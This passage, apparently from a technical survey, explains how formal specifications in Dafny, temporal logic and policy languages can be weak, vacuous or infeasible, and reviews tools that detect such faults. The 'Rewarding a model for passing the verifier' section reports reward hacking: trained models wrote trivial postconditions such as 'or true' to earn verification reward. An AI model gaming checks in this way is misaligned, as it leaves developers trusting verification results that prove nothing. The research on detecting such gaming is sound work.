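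Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that the program finishes and never reads past the end of the list, but this doesn't restrict what the program returns.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show how the first two rows can both arise when the specification is in a separate file. In one version, that file correctly defines "largest" under the name MaxCorrect, but the method has no postcondition, so nothing refers to the definition. In the other version, the postcondition refers to MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect only requires the result to be at least 0, so Dafny accepts a method that returns 0 when given 5, 3, 7. A reviewer who sees the name MaxCorrect in the postcondition may well not look up the definition.

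If the list may contain negative numbers, requiring the result to be at least 0 is both too strict and too loose. The largest of −5 and −3 is −3, which is below 0, so Dafny would reject a correct program and accept the one that always returns 0.

The precondition can also be wrong. Suppose the author wants to require that all the numbers differ, and writes that nums[i] ≠ nums[j] for all positions i and j. This includes pairs where i and j are the same position, so the first number would have to differ from itself. No list with a number in it meets the precondition, and any program satisfies the specification. The mistake resembles the one about the periodic word, where a "for all" accidentally included the period 0. It is exposed when another verified Dafny method calls this one, because Dafny makes the caller prove the precondition, but it can go unnoticed if no method does.

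### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible

Silva and colleagues sort specifications by how many outputs they allow for each admissible input, meaning an input that meets the precondition.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| strong | there is an admissible input, and each one has exactly one acceptable output | the full specification of Largest |
| weak | some admissible input has more than one acceptable output | only "the result is in the list" |
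| vacuous | there is no admissible input | the faulty "all numbers differ", with a non-empty list |
| infeasible | some admissible input has no acceptable output | the full postcondition, with empty lists allowed |

An empty list makes the full postcondition impossible, because the result has to be in the list.

The strength of a specification depends on its precondition as well as its postcondition. "The result is in the list" is weak for lists in general, but strong if the precondition admits only lists with a single number. An author can turn a weak specification into a strong one by excluding the inputs on which it is loose, so a program that satisfies a strong specification may not be useful on the inputs its users will have.

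### Two kinds of certificate

The authors' tool, DafnyCert, backs each label with a file that anyone can check by running Dafny.

A certificate of weakness contains a second program and an input. The second program verifies against the same specification as the original but gives a different output on that input. For the ladder method from the beginning, the second program always returned 0. DafnyCert finds such programs by mutating the original program and keeping the specification fixed, whereas model checkers mutate the formula. DafnyCert might add 1 to an arithmetic expression, swap the first two elements of a list, or replace the whole program with one that returns default values such as 0. It then runs the verifier on each mutant.

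A mutant that survives verification may behave exactly like the original program, so its survival doesn't prove that the specification is weak. DafnyCert therefore runs both programs on up to 200 inputs and looks for a difference. Among the methods for which the tool found no certificate, 72 turned out to have strong specifications, and 61 of those had at least one surviving mutant. Treating every surviving mutant as proof of weakness would have misjudged those 61 methods.

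The crudest mutation, which replaces the whole program with one that returns default values, was enough to expose 296 of the 431 weak specifications in one sample.

A certificate of strength needs a proof that no second output is possible. DafnyCert writes a small test program, which Silva and colleagues call a harness. It calls the method twice on equal inputs and states that the two results are equal. This looks trivial, since an ordinary program gives the same answer each time. But when Dafny checks a call, it ignores the method's code and uses only its specification. So to verify the harness, Dafny has to prove

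Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) → y = y′

for every admissible input x and all outputs y and y′, where Q is the postcondition. For Largest, the proof is short. Both results are in the list, and neither is smaller than any number in the list, so neither is smaller than the other.

The statement is a conditional, so it can be vacuously true. If no output is acceptable, or no input is admissible, the harness verifies because there is nothing to compare. DafnyCert rules out the first case by verifying the original program, which shows that every admissible input has an acceptable output. It checks for the second by running the *assert false* test on the harness, and rejects the certificate if the test finds a contradiction.

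That test can miss a contradiction. Suppose a precondition requires positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. No such numbers exist, but the proof is difficult, and a solver is unlikely to find it unaided. Silva and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the preconditions of their strong specifications can be met. One concrete input that satisfies a method's precondition would make this assumption unnecessary for that method. Certificates of weakness already contain such an input, and the tool's input generator found at least one for 96.4% of all the methods, so adding one to certificates of strength looks like an easy improvement.

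### What the certificates showed

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and DafnyCert certified 3,570 of them automatically. They completed four more by hand and had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 write the other 336 certificates, at about 27 cents each. Nobody has to trust the agent, because its certificates passed the same checks as the others.

Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak. The rate was 89% in VeriEquivBench, which language models wrote, and 23% in the much smaller Dafny-Synthesis, whose specifications people had reviewed. The reviewers had labelled 19 of the weak specifications in Dafny-Synthesis as strong.

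Many files in VeriEquivBench contain several methods under one label, so the fairest comparison uses files with a single method. In those files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" were weak (70.2%). This result reveals more about the label than about good specifications, because the label records which step produced a specification. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, first had Claude write a "strong" specification from each problem description, without requiring any program to verify against it. They then had it write a "weak" one together with a program that did verify. Silva and colleagues also had to leave out 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify. A specification that requires little is easier to verify, so the remaining "strong" specifications were likely to include many loose ones.

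Some labels were wrong in the other direction too. The certificates showed that 88 specifications labelled weak were strong. Two of the researchers read ten of these, and all ten matched their problem descriptions. In five of the ten cases, the specification labelled strong for the same problem had no postcondition.

Proof coverage, a check that takes less computation, performed poorly. ProofPulse, an earlier tool by three of the same researchers, classifies a specification as strong if the proof uses every line of the program. It classified 805 of the specifications as strong, but 393 of those were weak. A proof can use every line of one program even when a different program would also satisfy the specification.

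Some of the 3,323 specifications may be weak on purpose, like the instruction to find a route to bed 12. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) collects 581 programming contest problems, 489 of which have exactly one correct output for every input. The other 92 include problems that tell the contestant to print any valid answer, and a faithful specification of any of the 92 would count as weak here.

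A strong specification can also be wrong. If someone writes "smallest" where the customer wanted "largest", the specification still allows exactly one output. Silva and colleagues found one case in Dafny-Synthesis where the specification determined a unique result that didn't match the description.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues looked for a simpler fault. They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions to each problem in three coding benchmarks. The researchers counted how many solutions Dafny accepted, how many of those had any postcondition, and how many had a postcondition that mentioned a named definition from the specification.

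| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted, with any postcondition | Accepted, tied to a named definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Most of the solutions were still right, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's standard tests. However, only 1,270 passed a larger set of tests, so Dafny verified at least 355 programs that failed a test.

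The 1.9% figure measures the structure of a specification, not its meaning, as Vempaty and colleagues stress. A good postcondition such as "the result is twice x" fails the check if the author writes it directly into the method, while a named definition that is always true passes. The prompt also accounts for some of the result. It contained a worked example from the original method, which had a list of expected results instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model probably copied the pattern, so the figures don't show what it would write if asked for a full specification. They do show that an acceptance rate of 99.1% can be almost no evidence that results are correct.

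The same researchers' own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't mention a named definition. This rules out missing postconditions but not weak ones. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Errors in the translation or the tests could explain some of these failures.

A more direct check turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and a check of the preconditions to 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed their tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks, so most of these programs had faulty specifications even though they worked.

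### Rewarding a model for passing the verifier

When a developer trains a model on the verifier's verdict, writing weak specifications becomes the easy way to earn reward, much as avoiding *act* was the easy way to satisfy the reset clause on the grid. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. Rewarded for valid syntax and successful verification, the models learned to leave out anything hard to prove. Some wrote postconditions such as 500 ≤ 5000, or a real condition followed by "or true".

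The researchers then added a reward for specifications that were at least as strong as a reference specification Claude had written. A specification's precondition had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and on those inputs its postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition.

| Model size (parameters) | Verified, first reward | At least as strong, first reward | Verified, strength reward added | At least as strong, strength reward added |
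|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 92.8% | 20.7% | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 85.2% | 30.7% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | 92.6% | 37.3% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

After the change, fewer specifications verified but more of them were worth verifying, so a developer who looked only at the verification rate would have chosen the wrong model at every size.

Yan and colleagues later examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the strength reward. Sixty of the specifications (52.2%) were too weak, 51 (44.3%) did not verify, and only four (3.5%) were trivial, three of them with the postcondition "true". This doesn't conflict with the 94.7% that Vempaty and colleagues found among all accepted programs from a model whose worked example had no postcondition. The 3.5% covers only failures, from a model that had lost reward for writing trivial specifications. Training can apparently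 make empty specifications rare, and most of the remaining failures are specifications that have real content but still allow too much.

Those are harder to spot, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A program searches an n × n grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her row and column. The reference requires that the grid contain a princess and that the returned square hold her. The model trained for strength wrote two conditionals instead:

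- If the row and the column are both −1, there is no princess in the grid.
- If neither of them is −1, the returned square is in the grid and holds the princess.

As printed, this postcondition is not strictly stronger than the reference, although Yan and colleagues describe it that way because it also covers grids without a princess. If the program returns row −1 and column 7, both antecedents are false, so both conditionals are vacuously true. A program that always returns that answer satisfies the postcondition on every grid. The postcondition needs one more clause, requiring that the row and column either both be −1 or both differ from −1.

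### Nearly the right condition

Agarwal and colleagues gave language models contest problems in English and had them write only the precondition and postcondition, for a Rust verifier called Verus. They tested these specifications on real cases, many of them from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A good specification should reject the wrong outputs that the broken programs produced.

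One problem asks for the numbers from l to r to be split into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in each pair not both be even, which is necessary but not sufficient. Of the 45 possible pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, 31 have no common factor above 1, but the model's condition accepts 35. A few quick tests could easily miss all four extra pairs, which are 3 and 6, 3 and 9, 6 and 9, and 5 and 10.

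In another problem, the program chooses four sticks from a list to make a rectangle, and has to minimise P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. The same model correctly defined a comparison of two rectangles by this measure but never used it in the postcondition. The specification accepted a 9 × 15 rectangle, which scores about 17.1, although the list contained four sticks of length 1, which make a square that scores 16. A second model, Kimi K2.6, wrote a specification that required only two pairs of equal lengths, so it accepted sticks that weren't in the list, and even four sticks of length 0.

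Models also left out preconditions. One problem asks for a point that lies in all but at most one of the given rectangles, and guarantees that such a point exists. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted the guarantee. If the postcondition is correct, this omission makes the specification infeasible, because no point works for three rectangles that don't overlap. No program can then be verified against the specification, which gives its author a reason to recheck it. Leaving out a requirement on the output doesn't cause this failure, so the author gets no such warning.

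The results give a rough estimate of how often the mistakes are silent. The table shows the share of problems on which a specification accepted every valid input and correct output, and the share on which it also rejected every invalid input and incorrect output.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
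| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the difference is almost a fifth of the problems. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and asked it to solve them in Python. It solved 153, so the wrong specifications weren't simply due to the problems being too hard.

The model was also a poor judge of its own specifications. It approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

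### Systems that experts verified

Experts make these mistakes too, even in software they have spent years verifying. IronSpec, a tool from 2024, looks for specification bugs using simple sanity checks, proofs and small changes to the specification. According to Silva and colleagues, it found ten such bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and in each case an incorrect program still verified. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a formal description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the limit on the width of a field that holds constants inside instructions.

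The clearest case is IronFleet, a verified system that spreads a service over several machines. A network may deliver the same request twice, but the service should carry it out only once, or a customer might pay a bill twice. IronFleet's program filtered out duplicate requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues switched off the filtering code, and the program still passed verification.

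The gap harmed no users of the original IronFleet, because the program did more than its specification required. But an engineer or coding agent who later simplifies the program, relying on the verifier to catch mistakes, could remove the filter and the program would still pass verification.

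## Testing a specification when there is no system and no correct answer to compare

Fonseca and his colleagues found the gap in IronFleet by breaking a finished program and running the verifier again. Someone writing down a preference often has no program to break, because the preference is written first. Most other tests also need more than the specification. A model checker's vacuity test needs a model of the system, a strength certificate for a Dafny specification needs a verified program, and an equivalence test needs a formula that people already trust. Back-translation needs only the original sentence, but it failed to catch the misordered zeros of the Fresnel integral. A few checks need only the formulas, and one more also needs the author to answer a question.

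Suppose a head nurse gives the robot three instructions for a shift, and a language model translates them into formal logic. In this notation, F≤5 means "within five minutes" and G≤20 means "for the next twenty minutes".

| Rule | What the nurse said | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Call rule | When a patient calls, come within five minutes, or within ten if you are charging. | G(call → F≤5 come) ∧ G((call ∧ charging) → F≤10 come) |
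| Charging rule | At some time in the first thirty minutes, start charging and keep charging for twenty. | F≤30(charging → G≤20 charging) |
| Quiet rule | Keep the ward quiet. | G ¬call |

All three translations are wrong. In the call rule, the five-minute limit applies to every call, including calls that arrive while the robot is charging, so the ten-minute limit never gives it any extra time. The charging rule has → where it needs ∧. The nurse's last sentence was about noise from the robot, but the formula forbids patients to call. Six checks would report the following:

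| Check | What it needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability and validity | each formula, and the whole set | Some run satisfies the whole set. Every possible run satisfies the charging rule. |
| Inherent vacuity | one formula at a time | "Charging" makes no difference in the call rule or the charging rule. |
| Vacuity across the set | all the formulas together | Given the quiet rule, the call rule's condition never arises. |
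| Timed debugging | all the formulas, with their time limits | Both halves of the call rule and the whole charging rule are redundant. |
| Counting | the formulas and a small world | The set admits 64 of 512 possible runs. |
| Distinguishing situations | two candidate formulas and the author | "A patient calls while the robot is charging, and it arrives ten minutes later. Is that acceptable?" |

### Always true or never true

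A formula is satisfiable if at least one run makes it true, and valid if every run does. The same kind of solver can test for both, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Whatever a robot does, it violates an unsatisfiable formula and complies with a valid one.

The charging rule is valid, meaning that every possible behavior satisfies it, including never charging. If the robot is off the charger at any moment in the first thirty minutes, the conditional is vacuously true at that moment, which is enough for F≤30. Otherwise, the robot charges for the whole thirty minutes, and therefore for the first twenty, which also satisfies the rule.

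Each rule is worth testing separately, as well as the whole set. The quiet rule excludes some runs, so the set isn't valid, and testing only the set would not reveal that the charging rule is empty. Conversely, two rules can each be satisfiable and still contradict each other.

This check finds only the extremes. Most of the formulas from Quansah and Bonnah's translator passed it with the wrong meaning.

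### Parts that make no difference in any system

Model checkers look for idle parts of a formula by replacing them and checking the system again. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues adapted this test to formulas without a system. A formula is inherently vacuous if one can replace some part of it with anything at all and the result is still equivalent to the original. Their example is

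G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

which requires a later grant whether or not the system is busy. It is equivalent to GF grant, so "busy" makes no difference.

They prove that a formula has this property exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, so no design can make the idle part matter. In theory, the check is no harder than testing satisfiability. The altered formula always implies the original, so the solver only has to look for a run that satisfies the original and violates the altered one.

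In the call rule, replacing "charging" with "true" turns the second half into "come within ten minutes of any call". The first half already guarantees that, so the formula's meaning doesn't change. From this, an engineer can tell that the exception for charging has no effect.

When part of a formula occurs twice, the result can depend on whether the tool replaces the occurrences separately or together. In the charging rule, replacing only the first "charging" with "true" changes the meaning, giving F≤30 G≤20 charging, which is what the nurse wanted. Replacing only the second with "false" also changes the meaning. The tool finds the fault only if it replaces both at once, because F≤30(x → G≤20 x) is true whatever x is. In grant ∨ (up U grant), however, the first "grant" is idle, and a tool finds this only if it replaces that occurrence separately. A thorough tool therefore has to try both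 methods.

Fisman and colleagues argue that such faults are common in practice, and cite a real hardware block in which nine of 17 formulas were redundant. Some faults come from slips, such as a missing ¬ that turns two cases into one. Others arise when several people each write part of a specification and nobody notices how the parts interact. But a part that has no effect isn't always a mistake. Designers may write separate rules for two modes that currently require the same response, because they expect to refine the rules later.

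The same framework includes a stricter test, which looks for a stronger formula that some system could still implement. For example, a rule might require that every request eventually gets one of two kinds of grant. Deleting either kind leaves a rule that a system can implement, so the test reports both deletions. The designer may want neither deletion, but the report might make her realise that she should have required both kinds of grant. This test is one of the few ways to find a weak specification without a system, but it also raises a false alarm whenever an author deliberately leaves a choice open.

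### One rule that disarms another

The quiet rule passes the checks so far. It is satisfiable, it isn't valid, and no part of it is idle. The harm comes from its effect on the call rule.

In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) describe two requirements about holding a button. The first covers what happens if somebody holds it for more than five seconds, and the second forbids holding it for more than three. The pair passes the usual consistency test, but the first requirement can never apply if the second is met. They call a requirement vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one.

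The algorithm turns each requirement into an automaton that tracks how close a run has come to breaking it. It combines the automata and, for each requirement, looks for a run that reaches the last stage before a breach. For the call rule, that stage is a call still waiting for an answer. No run can reach that stage under the quiet rule, so the rest of the call rule has no effect.

Post and colleagues applied the algorithm to ten software components from car projects at Bosch, with 258 requirements in total. Engineers had already reviewed all the requirements informally. The algorithm proved that eight components had no vacuous requirement, ran out of memory on one, and found a mistake in the largest, which had 81 requirements. One requirement in that component began "if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver is braking". Another gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", which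 the formal version expressed as 0 < pedal < 100, so the pedal could never be at 0 and the first requirement's condition could never hold. More than sixty requirements separated the two in the document, and reviewers had missed the clash. Finding and repairing it took about half an hour.

One vacuous requirement in 258 is far below the 20% that IBM reported for first verification runs. Post and colleagues believe that manual reviews remove most such mistakes, and these requirements had been through one. The engineers mainly valued the proof that no vacuous requirement was left, which a review can't provide. Whether a proof is feasible depends less on the number of requirements than on how they interact. The set of 81 requirements produced an automaton with seven states, while the set that exhausted the memory had ten requirements and an automaton with 2,520 states.

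For preferences, the check predictably raises a false alarm on any rule about what to do after another rule is broken. For example, it flags "if you hit someone, call a nurse" when the specification also includes "never hit anyone".

### Requirements with time limits

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, describes a debugger for requirements with time limits. The debugger tests a specification for validity and unsatisfiability first, then for redundant clauses, and then for parts of clauses that have no effect. If a specification fails one test, its author has to revise it before the next.

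They ran it on specifications from a study in which 30 people used a graphical tool to formalize ten statements about cars. Twenty of the participants came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten worked in industry.

| Test | Specifications tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and satisfiability | 87 | 5 |
| Redundant clauses | 82 | 9 |
| Idle parts | 73 | 5 |

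The other 68 passed, though they weren't necessarily correct. One of the five that failed the first test had the same form as the charging rule. The task was to state that the car exceeds a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays above it for 20 seconds. In a separate online survey, a person with a background in formal logic gave the same always-true answer.

Specifications that set thresholds on measured quantities need an extra step. For example, in "within ten seconds, either the speed exceeds 100, or it exceeds 80 within a further ten seconds", the first option is redundant because a car above 100 is also above 80. A solver that treats the two thresholds as unrelated propositions can't detect this. The debugger therefore splits the speeds into ranges that don't overlap, such as "above 100" and "above 80 but at most 100".

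Time limits also make the computation harder. One specification took 11 hours to check, although it mentioned only four conditions. For some formulas, a solver can drop the time limits and still get a correct answer. In eight tests, doing so made the check 36 to 333 times faster.

One result from the study shows why an author shouldn't simply delete what a check reports as redundant. The task was to state that, at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the car will exceed 100 within the next ten seconds. A participant wrote that, but added a second clause saying the car is above 100 for the whole 40 seconds. The debugger correctly reported the first clause as redundant, since the second implies it. But the first clause was the right translation, and the mistake was adding the second.

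The nurse's rules have the same problem. If no patient ever calls, both halves of the call rule hold automatically, and the charging rule also holds. Deleting everything redundant would therefore leave only G ¬call, the rule that most badly misrepresents what she said. A check can prove that part of a formula is redundant, but no analysis of the formula can recover what its author meant that part to do, because the formula doesn't record it.

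### Counting what the rules exclude

One way to measure a rule's strength is to count the runs it allows. If a run has three moments, five minutes apart, and "call", "come" and "charging" can each be true or false at each moment, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible runs. A call that is still unanswered at the last moment counts as a breach.

| Rule | Runs admitted, out of 512 |
|---|---|
| Call rule, as translated | 312 |
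| Call rule, as the nurse meant it | 328 |
| Charging rule, as translated | 512 |
| Quiet rule, as translated | 64 |
| All three translations together | 64 |

The counts show that the charging rule excludes nothing and that the call rule excludes nothing beyond what the quiet rule already does. But a low count is not a sign of quality. The nurse's faulty set admits only 12.5% of runs, compared with 64% for a correct call rule, because it excludes every run in which a patient calls and the robot comes. Equal counts are no better evidence of quality, as the swapped formulas about nurses showed.

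For long runs, entropy is a more convenient measure. If a rule allows N runs of length n, its entropy is the value that log₂(N)/n approaches as n grows. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices left open at each step. With no rules, the entropy is 3 bits per step. The quiet rule reduces it to 2, and so does the whole set of rules. The translated call rule reduces it only to about 2.83.

Entropy doesn't reflect every requirement. If the call rule had no deadline, its entropy would be 3 bits, the same as with no rule, because a later visit can make any finite record acceptable. A correct charging rule would also score 3 bits, because it restricts only a fixed number of steps at the beginning of the shift, which doesn't affect the long-run average.

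Similar measures exist for access control, where a policy states who may do what on a computer system. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating such policies, cites 2022 work on quantifying how permissive they are. A security team could use a count of permitted requests to notice that an edit permits far more than intended, but it would still have to look at the newly permitted requests to decide whether they are a problem.

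### Asking the author about one situation

Given two candidate formulas, a solver can look for a run that satisfies one and violates the other, and someone can describe that run to the author in ordinary words. The two versions of the call rule disagree on 16 of the 512 runs. In all 16, a patient calls while the robot is charging and the robot arrives ten minutes later, so one question to the nurse settles which version she meant.

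The method needs a second candidate that differs from the first where the first is wrong. An engineer can ask several language models for translations, or make small changes to the one she has, such as replacing → with ∧. If every candidate contains the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. That could easily happen with the quiet rule, because a translator that has only the words "call", "come" and "charging" can't express noise. In that case it helps to show the nurse a situation that the single formula forbids. She would object at once if told that the robot's rules don't allow a patient to call and get a visit a minute later.

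Clark and Katz's grammar-based program needs no answer from the author, and it abstains when its analysis is inconclusive. But it can't determine which of several possible readings the author meant.

People review policies much better when they can see what the policies allow. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes the set of requests a policy permits and turns it into a readable summary. In a user study where participants reviewed policy changes, the summaries raised accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explain policies fluently but can't reason precisely about what the policies permit, even when working from their own explanations. A model can therefore help word a summary, but the content should come from an exact computation.

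### Commercial tools that turn policies into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which runs several of these tests and compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the software extracts variables and mostly if-then rules. When an employee asks a question, several language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into values for the variables. A solver then tests those values against the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) uses the same kind of translation for financial rules but puts the rules in the agent's prompt to guide its reasoning before it answers.

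The service warns about translated statements that are always true or always false. It also produces a quality report on the rules, which AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes. The report lists conflicting rules, variables and category values that no rule uses, and groups of rules with no variable in common. Here is its example of a conflict:

- If an employee is full-time, she is eligible for leave.
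- If an employee has worked for six months or less, she is not eligible for leave.

These rules are logically consistent, but together they imply that no full-time employee has worked for six months or less, just as two of the hospital's earlier orders implied that patients never call. The service reports a conflict because it takes an employee's circumstances as given, so it returns "impossible" for a full-time employee who has worked for three months. The same approach would expose the quiet rule, since it would return "impossible" for any situation with a call.

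One suggested repair merges the two rules into "if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than six months, she is eligible". This removes the conflict, but the merged rule no longer excludes anyone. For somebody who has worked for three months, it is vacuously true whether or not she gets leave. If the company wants to refuse her, it has to keep the second rule as well.

The service can also catch this kind of gap with a test that generates situations the rules allow, starting with those most likely to be wrong, for the customer to accept or reject. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the policy makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after 12 months, but the generated situation has a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. A customer who rejects it can explain why, and the software proposes a change to the rules. When the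 language models produce conflicting translations of a rule, the service also shows up to two situations in which the translations differ.

The nurse's call rule has a fault that AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns about. An exception overrides the general rule in ordinary speech, but in logic all the rules apply at once, so the author has to write the exception into the general rule. Here, that means limiting the five-minute deadline to calls that arrive when the robot isn't charging.

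All of these tests depend on the policy's variables. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may report the claim as valid, though it will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate. Since late 2025, the service has also generated test questions and answers from the customer's document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). These tests can expose a bad translation of the document, but not a rule that the document leaves out. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results are only as good as the policy's definition.

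A second AWS product controls what AI agents may do. Its users describe rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar, a language for access policies. AWS checks whether the resulting policies permit too much or too little, and whether they contain conditions that nothing can satisfy.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a similar system and tested it on agents that work with medical records. One program rejects policies with syntax errors, contradictions or vacuous rules. A language model separately judges whether the policies match the instructions, because the first program can't. The instructions came from a safety policy with 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand.

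Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the new policies and counted how many the policies blocked. On ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the policies blocked 253 of them. A policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 259, so this rate doesn't show that the rules are right, although the paper presents it as a strong result. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change, fired 416 times each. The benchmark had no safety policy of its own, so many of the agents may not have known about these requirements. A better test would include runs in which an agent follows every rule before changing a record, to check that the policies allow the change. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that block too much.
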